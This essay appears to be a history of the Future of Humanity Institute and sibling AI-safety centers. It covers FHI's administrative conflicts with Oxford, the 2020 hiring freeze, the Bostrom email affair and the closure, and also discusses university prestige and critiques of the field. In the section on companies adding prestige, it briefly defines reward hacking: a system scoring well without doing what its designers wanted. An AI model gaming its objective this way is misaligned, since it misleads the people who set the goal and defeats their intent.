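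FHI's administrators tried to make up for the delays by working harder. Flynn confirmed that Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's operations, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. He admired her for it but thought nobody should work like that, and said such sacrifices had later damaged people's health, families and sometimes careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had disliked the same habit years earlier. He complained that FHI praised people for working absurd hours instead of fixing whatever made them necessary, and said this was one of his reasons for leaving.

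### Who was being difficult?

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", in which rigid rules and slow decisions stifled staff who liked to move fast. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Bostrom told Ough that by 2019 or 2020 there were new rules and procedures meant "to throw sand into the gears", and that he wished he had closed FHI himself at that point.

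Sandberg was gentler in a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024). He compared Oxford to a coral reef with nooks where colorful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and had to either enlarge the hole, which upsets the neighbors, or stay exposed to predators. In this comparison, things can end badly without anyone being malicious. The comparison also fits his admission that FHI had put too little effort into its relationship with the Faculty.

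Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of that relationship from 2011 until he left for Cambridge, puts more of the blame on FHI. When he arrived, he recalls, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him, and the two began meeting monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been skipping or tell somebody who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been causing the administrator a great deal of extra work. After that, he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

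Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that a center with unusual ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways. He remembers Bostrom fighting over things as small as cups and fonts, and refusing to follow procedures that would not have hindered anyone's research. This used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important requests. He thinks Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty was probably the largest cause of what happened later.

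One can defend Bostrom by arguing that universities constantly push unusual groups to become ordinary, and that a director who gives way on small things may end up giving way on large ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agrees, saying that FHI could not have started under anyone else and that Bostrom's stubbornness both protected its ideas and caused its administrative troubles. But he complains that Bostrom didn't choose his battles. The Gmail dispute supports this complaint, since FHI's ideas didn't depend on which email program it used. Kulveit's forecasts and Dafoe's second job, however, did affect the institute's work, and a friendly monthly meeting might not have solved either problem.

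Ó hÉigeartaigh's account warrants caution because he left before the worst years, admits his frustration may color his judgment, and went on to run a sibling center at Cambridge. He also says that by the later period both sides may have been too angry for his approach to work. But other insiders made similar criticisms. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff. Oliver Habryka, who had sharply attacked Ó hÉigeartaigh's version online, became more sympathetic to it after talking privately with others from FHI. The early trouble was therefore probably fixable, and Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have fixed it for a few years. The evidence is much less clear for the period after 2018.

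### From a record grant to a freeze

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was unrestricted, so FHI no longer had to choose projects to please a funder, but it still needed the Faculty's approval to hire people with the money. According to FHI, much of the grant went unspent as a result. Oxford does not seem to have published its own figures.

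Some of FHI's staff expected trouble. A longtime member told Ough that in 2019 colleagues listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", and a hiring freeze was among the specific suggestions. Ough also writes that the actual freeze, in late 2020, came as a shock, but it cannot have surprised everyone.

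The freeze is well documented. Sandberg says the Faculty stopped both hiring and fundraising from 2020, FHI said the same when it closed, and Oxford has not publicly denied it. It is less certain who made the decision, because Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university rather than the Faculty. FHI occasionally negotiated an exception to the freeze.

Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his magazine article believed that the freeze and similar measures were designed to throttle FHI. They may be right, but none of them seems to have published anything from the Faculty that confirms this. An overstretched office might also freeze a group's hiring until the office could cope with the group's existing staff. The magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, as its editors disclosed, though Ough gave the university a chance to reply.

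The hiring freeze made FHI shrink almost at once, because it depended on replacing people every two or three years. An institute with mostly permanent staff would have suffered less. Sandberg concedes in his essay that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". The freeze on fundraising probably did less damage at first, because FHI already had more money than it could spend. By the time Singh left in June 2022, FHI had as few staff as when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours.

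FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". Approaching the vice-chancellor had worked in 2005, when James Martin was offering him a new school that he wanted. This time a donor was asking a later vice-chancellor to overrule one of the university's faculties about people the faculty employed. The claim that the appeal made things worse is again an inference FHI's staff drew from Oxford's reaction.

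Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. He had sent his letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. It eventually reached the Faculty, but not through him. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

In the same year, FHI lost its largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg blames the Faculty's restrictions, but GovAI gave a more specific reason at the time, in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Dafoe, its director, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. The university told the team that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his Oxford appointment. The team had already considered becoming a nonprofit because it would have much less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford.

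The two explanations are compatible, but GovAI's is closer to the event and refers to a specific decision. It may also be a little too polite, since several of the people involved still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organization. The refusal may have had a reasonable basis. One of the first readers to comment on the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one helped lead it, and an Oxford administrator could reasonably have asked the same. The university does not seem to have explained its decision publicly.

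### The email investigation and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody had been searching the archives of a mailing list he had used in the 1990s, so he published the worst of his messages first. In 1996, as an example of blunt speech, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he had used a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said it had never accurately represented his views. He also wrote that he would leave it to others to debate whether genes played any part in differences between groups, which many readers thought made the apology worse.

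A university spokesperson told a reporter that Oxford was investigating but already "condemns in the strongest terms possible the views" in Bostrom's email (The Daily Beast, *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*). Oxford then suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Ough was told that when the colleagues asked about the institute's future, the university would not discuss it because it was a matter for the director.

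The investigation took seven months and ended in Bostrom's favor, and he went back to work. On 10 August the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom himself published these extracts from a longer letter, but Oxford has not disputed them.

FHI's senior staff were meanwhile looking for a way to save the institute. They discussed leaving Bostrom in charge of research and hiring a chief executive to run everything else, which might have addressed many of Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints. Besides pursuing the talks with the Faculty of Physics, they considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The following March an IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing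 and he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

The university gave the public almost no explanation for closing the institute. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. The university gave the Oxford Times a different statement, saying that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Ough sent detailed questions and received the same statement as the Oxford Times. The Faculty's chair declined to comment, and the Faculty has never publicly given its account.

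Bostrom says Oxford told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email had played any part, the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account. The timing partly supports that denial, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused it. But the email may still have lost FHI any remaining support among people who could have saved it. The bandwidth explanation is plausible for an institute with FHI's turnover, but FHI had millions of pounds it could not spend, and neither side seems to have explained why some of that money could not pay for more administrators.

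The Faculty seems to have been tired of FHI as an organization more than of its questions. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which promised big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. The lab had an entirely new staff and, Ough notes, paid much more respect to classical philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute was also still open at the time. However, AI had become a much safer subject for a philosophy faculty by 2024.

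### Cambridge and Berkeley

Much less is known about how the other centers got on with their administrators. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER from day to day as its executive director, and Stephen Cave did the same at CFI, so neither center relied on a famous professor to handle its administration. CRASSH, which hosted both centers, had helped CFI win its grant, and even Habryka thought that Cambridge left their researchers fairly free.

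The friction Ó hÉigeartaigh describes at Cambridge was mostly about who decided what. He was far too junior to have Bostrom's freedom, and he answered to a board of senior professors, most of whom did not work on existential risk and saw it differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his took little part in running the center. In 2015 he considered resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. CSER's work was therefore a compromise among several people, which frustrated him as its director. But the board's professors had spent years at Cambridge, so they could presumably warn him when a plan would annoy the university and speak up for the center when it needed help. After Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI, nobody there filled that role, or at least not as successfully.

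Even less is documented about Berkeley. Stuart Russell led CHAI, and an assistant director joined him about a year after the launch. Nobody seems to have published a complaint about the university's administrators. CHAI may have needed less from them. Most of its researchers were doctoral students, and the university already had procedures for admitting, paying and examining them. Russell's colleagues already had their posts. Funding through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative presumably also let CHAI avoid some of the university's procedures.

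The comparison is lopsided because FHI closed, which gave its staff a reason to write about their administrators and left them little to lose by doing so. People who still work at Cambridge or Berkeley have to keep dealing with theirs, so either university may have had similar problems that went unreported, such as a grant that took 400 emails.

### Famous elsewhere

The freeze began in 2020, when FHI was getting more outside attention than ever. Bostrom had been on bestseller lists and in the *New Yorker* years earlier. That March, Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. In the first months of the pandemic, officials from several governments used forecasts by FHI's researchers. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book at the United Nations. FHI also helped write a report that year on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which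 a government minister praised in a speech.

These admirers had no authority to approve contracts in the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI's fame did not win the Faculty's consent and may well have made it harder to get. Success outside Oxford brought FHI more money, visitors and projects, which meant more work for the administrators who had to approve them. It also gave Bostrom and his staff good reason to think their time was too valuable to spend on risk assessments.

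## How much the universities' names added

Most of FHI's outside admirers knew it as an institute at Oxford, so the university's name may account for a good deal of its legitimacy. Nobody can test how the same researchers and papers would have been received without that name. The best available evidence comes from groups that worked on the same questions without a famous name, and from the order in which things happened.

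### What a famous name could buy

A famous university's name probably helped with the press. CSER's launch drew wide coverage before the center had any employees. By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, had worked on superintelligent AI for 12 years. In 2010 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, still thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell, 2010). But journalists may have been more interested in Martin Rees than in Cambridge, and a famous university's name also attracts bad publicity. The Daily Beast's headline about Bostrom's old email called him a "Top Oxford Philosopher". *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), named Oxford and Silicon Valley as the main bases of a movement whose influence alarmed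 her.

FHI reached several governments, which are harder to reach than newspapers. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the British Parliament invited to present their work, and says that Allan Dafoe spoke to a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defense. Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. Some of this access came before the pandemic drew attention to catastrophes. For example, the British government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on existential risk by Ord and Nick Beckstead in his annual report for 2014.

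Oxford's name probably helped FHI get invited to give evidence, because an official who needs a witness on an unusual subject can defend choosing someone from Oxford without having read the papers. However, nobody seems to have published the reasons for the invitations. Oxford also gave FHI practical help, since the Martin School supported its institutes' policy work around the world. FHI did not always publish under Oxford's name. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published the 2021 report on Britain's resilience that a minister praised.

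Recruits to FHI accepted short contracts, Oxford's pay scales and an office with few windows. According to Ough, some of the administrators could have earned vast corporate salaries elsewhere. Having Oxford on a CV would help explain their choice, but so would the chance to work with Bostrom. Carrick Flynn, for example, already had a degree from Yale, so he probably had less need of Oxford's name. Being part of the university was a clearer advantage. FHI could offer scholarships to doctoral students already at Oxford, in nearly every division, while a nonprofit like MIRI could not have awarded them doctorates.

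A university affiliation now matters less for recruitment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Admission to MATS is now nearly as competitive as admission to Harvard.

Funders might care most about a university's name, because they often have to judge work they cannot assess themselves. In 2011 Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute that he knew very little about AI research, so he looked at how better-informed people treated the institute. If its staff had rare insight, he wrote, they ought to be able to turn it into "impressive achievements/affiliations". Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) quote this passage in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published,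 the institute cited Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as its two biggest supporters, and Karnofsky replied that he still saw few impressive achievements.

A year later, Karnofsky was still complaining about the Singularity Institute's "lack of impressive endorsements", in a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the full post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

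A post at Oxford would have met part of Karnofsky's demand, and the institute's supporters drew on an Oxford event instead. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, urging other developers to listen to the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Looks had said this at FHI's first conference on AI, in Oxford.

Karnofsky later changed his mind, but not because the institute had gained better affiliations. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field specialized in AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom, who headed an Oxford institute, or MIRI's staff, who had no university affiliation. Open Philanthropy, which he led, gave MIRI about $14 million between 2016 and 2023, not far short of what it had given CHAI by mid-2022. A university's name therefore seems to have helped most before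 a funder had formed its own opinion.

### Why FHI's staff stayed at Oxford

FHI's staff evidently valued Oxford's name, because they gave up a good deal to keep it. After the hiring freeze began in 2020, leaving the university would have let them recruit again, set their own salaries and raise money. They knew it was possible because the governance team, GovAI, left in 2021. But Ough reports that they were reluctant to follow because they valued their association with Oxford, and they stayed as the institute shrank.

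What people give up is usually better evidence than what they say, but the staff may have had other reasons to stay. The university held FHI's unspent millions, and FHI might not have been able to take the money with it if it left. Some staff may also have needed a university post for a visa or a later academic job.

FHI's two best-known authors made opposite choices about keeping Oxford's name. Bostrom came to wish that he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative was registered as a company in August 2023, while FHI was still open, and Bostrom's website later listed him as its principal researcher. Ord stayed at the university and went to the Oxford Martin School.

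### Who lent prestige to whom

The closure started an argument about whether FHI or Oxford had benefited more. In the comments on the online announcement of Sandberg's history, one reader asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with the university at all, since it was bringing Oxford both prestige and money. A commenter called Rebecca was confused by the question because she thought it was obviously Oxford that had given FHI prestige.

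Another, Linch, argued that FHI would have brought Oxford more prestige than it got in return, especially if Oxford had let it thrive. He expected people to forget most academic philosophy, even from famous universities, but thought FHI's work might be an exception. Rebecca replied that influence differs from prestige, because people can use an idea without knowing who thought of it, and powerful people can admire someone whom it is taboo to mention. Her example was Andrew Tate, an online personality with a great deal of influence and no prestige. Linch answered that influence more or less becomes prestige with age, as new money becomes old money.

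Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a compromise. He wrote that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford and benefited significantly, but that in the longer run "it gets paid back (with interest!)". He admitted that the metaphor was imperfect because FHI did not lose any prestige by repaying it.

The first half of his account, that Oxford's name helped FHI, is easy to accept, because in 2005 everyone had heard of Oxford and hardly anyone had heard of FHI. Evidence that FHI added to Oxford's standing in return is harder to find. Oxford is about nine centuries old, and an institute of 40 people could hardly have changed its standing measurably. The Faculty of Philosophy had done much of the administrative work, and it mainly valued papers that other philosophers cited. Another commenter pointed out that the list of ideas FHI's admirers were proud of would look short to a philosophy faculty after nearly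 two decades. A prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, which shows that FHI had influence but would not have raised the Faculty's standing among other philosophers.

FHI's connections could also harm Oxford's prestige. Ough writes that Elon Musk's enthusiasm for the institute later became a hazard to its reputation. In 2022 FHI's staff were among the many people who traveled to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations. His fraud came to light that autumn, and the story of Bostrom's email broke two months later. By early 2023 an Oxford administrator could reasonably have thought that lending FHI the university's name had become a liability, although the hiring freeze had begun long before. Linch may still be right, but his claim is about how people will see FHI decades from now.

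### Groups without a university

MIRI spread its ideas and attracted recruits without a university's name. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with helping to bring them into the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to both Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who is self-taught.

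David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed research on AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". MIRI may have suffered from this more than FHI or CHAI did, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of a university's name, because much of the work in MIRI's circle appeared on web forums instead of at conferences. A group at Oxford that published this way would also have struggled to impress computer scientists. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at the usual venues, some said they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

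Companies could also add prestige. *Mind the Gap!* credits a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google, which probably impressed AI researchers at least as much as a post in an Oxford philosophy faculty would have.

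The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, had no host university either. Within a year it had held the Puerto Rico conference, published Russell's open letter and received $10 million from Musk. The new nonprofit was soon funding an Oxford institute, as FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in its first round of grants. But FLI relied heavily on professors. Max Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT, was one of its founders, and Russell and Stephen Hawking publicly supported it.

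GovAI comes closest to a test of how much Oxford's name added, because the same team worked first inside the university and then outside it. Sandberg says GovAI has had great success since leaving, though he has some interest in saying so because he blames the Faculty for its departure. Even if he is right, the team had already spent four years building its reputation as part of Oxford. Its experience suggests that an established group can do without a university's name, but it doesn't show that an unknown group could have done so in 2005.

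### What else changed

Progress in AI, the most obvious rival explanation for the centers' acceptance, could explain the last two centers but not the first two. FHI opened seven years before the image recognition results of autumn 2012, and CSER's founders had published their plans in June of that year. By the time the Leverhulme Trust chose CFI in 2015 and Russell launched CHAI in 2016, AI was improving quickly enough to interest even cautious academics who had read no philosophy.

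Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is also a plausible cause. Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Karnofsky said the book and FLI's open letter had changed his view of AI risk. But *Superintelligence* was partly a product of Oxford. Bostrom worked on it for about five years at FHI, where colleagues discussed his drafts, and the university's press published it.

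The Puerto Rico conference and the letter of January 2015 were less closely tied to any university, though FHI's staff took part in the conference. Musk's money followed within days, and Ough calls it the first major funding for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy then made the subject a priority, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that it had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. None of this helped to found FHI or CSER, but it changed what FHI could afford.

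FHI's income is a rough way to separate these causes. Before 2016, it had raised a little over £4 million in about ten years, not counting public research grants. Between 2015 and 2018 it won more than £17 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy. FHI had Oxford's name throughout, so the name alone cannot explain the increase. Over the same years MIRI, which had no university affiliation, was refused a grant and later received grants worth millions.

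The universities' names probably mattered most before 2014, when the subject had little else to give it credibility. Oxford's name let FHI survive long enough to benefit when AI improved and rich donors became interested. After that, the new money and the progress in AI explain more of the growth than the names do, and CHAI's launch owed more to Russell's standing in his field than to Berkeley's fame.

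### Conditions for an intellectual movement

Sociologists have tried to say in general when a new subject wins acceptance. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study organized efforts to change what a field works on or how it works. They treat these efforts as political, because a field has limited attention, jobs and money, and a new program takes some of them from existing ones. They offer four propositions:

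1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its main tendencies.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as funding, jobs and intellectual prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when it has places where its members can spend time with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on framing its ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

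MIRI was interested in the theory too. In July 2014 its director interviewed Frickel for the institute's website (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. Ideas succeed, he said, when their champions build networks and alliances to support them.

The table applies the four propositions to each center as it stood when it was founded.

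| Center | High-status critics | Money | Places to meet recruits | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005 | Partly: Savulescu had a chair, but Bostrom did not | Enough for three years | Few; its blog and conferences came later | Practical ethics |
| CSER, 2012 | Rees and Price | Seed money only | Public lectures and FHI's conferences | One group of risks among several |
| CFI, 2015 | Price, Russell and other professors | £10 million | FHI and CSER | AI's benefits as well as its dangers |
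| CHAI, 2016 | Russell | $5.6 million | Berkeley's doctoral program | A technical problem in AI |

FHI had money and an acceptable framing, and it could hire at once even though no academic of Rees's rank backed it. CSER had the most eminent founders of the four, but it waited almost three years for the grant that paid for its first large research team. In these two cases, money did more than status to get research started. CFI and CHAI met all four conditions, partly because FHI had spent a decade creating some of them. In 2006, for example, several people at FHI helped start the blog Overcoming Bias, which later gave rise to LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers now meet.

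In this theory, a university's name is one resource among several. That seems about right, but the table is weak support for the theory because it includes only successes. A professor with good allies, money and a sensible framing may have proposed a similar center and been turned down without anyone writing about it. Frickel himself warned that case studies reveal little about the broader forces behind such movements, and he wanted more comparisons between disciplines and countries.

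### One school of thought

Some critics think the universities and donors succeeded too well. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, argue that a single outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

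Cremer and Kemp object that this outlook affects even the definition of the risk. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so a sustainable and fair next billion years without major technological progress would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. They also list the billionaires and foundations that paid for the field, which they call "decidedly elitist".

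To show how dominant the approach is, they count 1,046 citations of two papers by Bostrom and 24 of a paper that proposed an alternative. They admit the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013, and the alternative in 2018, so his had more time to collect citations. By 2021, his had averaged about 39 citations per paper per year, and the alternative about eight. Adjusting for age reduces the gap from more than fortyfold to roughly fivefold, which still supports their point.

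Cremer and Kemp worry that researchers may build their own values into estimates and policies that affect everyone else, though they do not claim that an unrepresentative view must be false. They want the field to study extinction separately from the ethics of the far future and to let the public help decide its policies. A later version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), adds that the field's approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risks.

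Cremer said that some senior scholars had tried to stop the 2021 paper, mostly because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified, and at least one prominent effective altruist responded by offering to fund more criticism. But if researchers censor themselves to avoid offending donors, the field can narrow even when no donor refuses a grant.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar concentration of influence. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Much of the activity they studied takes place outside universities, so the paper is better evidence about the community's networks and money than about what the prestige of Oxford or Berkeley added.

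More recent critics object to what the field leaves out. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that researchers at elite universities and large AI companies often prefer technical and quantitative methods, which pushes aside research that involves talking to the people AI affects. That complaint is fairer to CHAI than to FHI, which critics more often found too speculative. *Whose Safety?* (2026) links the field's intellectual roots to eugenics and objects that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly ignore discrimination. Where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true, but anyone can check what the frameworks omit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* more modestly proposes that researchers document their work openly enough for outsiders to challenge it.

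Defenders reply that people with different values can reasonably specialize in different problems, and that other donors are free to fund other approaches. They also argue that a democratic vote on research money would rarely choose a neglected subject. The centers' history partly supports this last argument, since two public funders turned down CSER's early proposals. The argument about other donors is weaker, because few gave on a similar scale, and a young researcher who disagreed with the main donor could not easily find another.

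The complaint that the centers depended on one like-minded donor also fits the later years better than the early ones. FHI's early money came mainly from James Martin's school and an insurer. CSER's first large grant came from a Templeton foundation, and CFI's came from the Leverhulme Trust. These funders had little in common, and none was part of effective altruism. The dependence came later, with Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI and FHI.

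The centers employed some of their own critics, including Cremer and Kemp. Taillandier, who says in a study that effective altruists try to remake academic fields from within, works at CFI. Sandberg accepts part of the criticism. He writes that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably that its members came to share a model of the world and the future that needed "more constant challenge".
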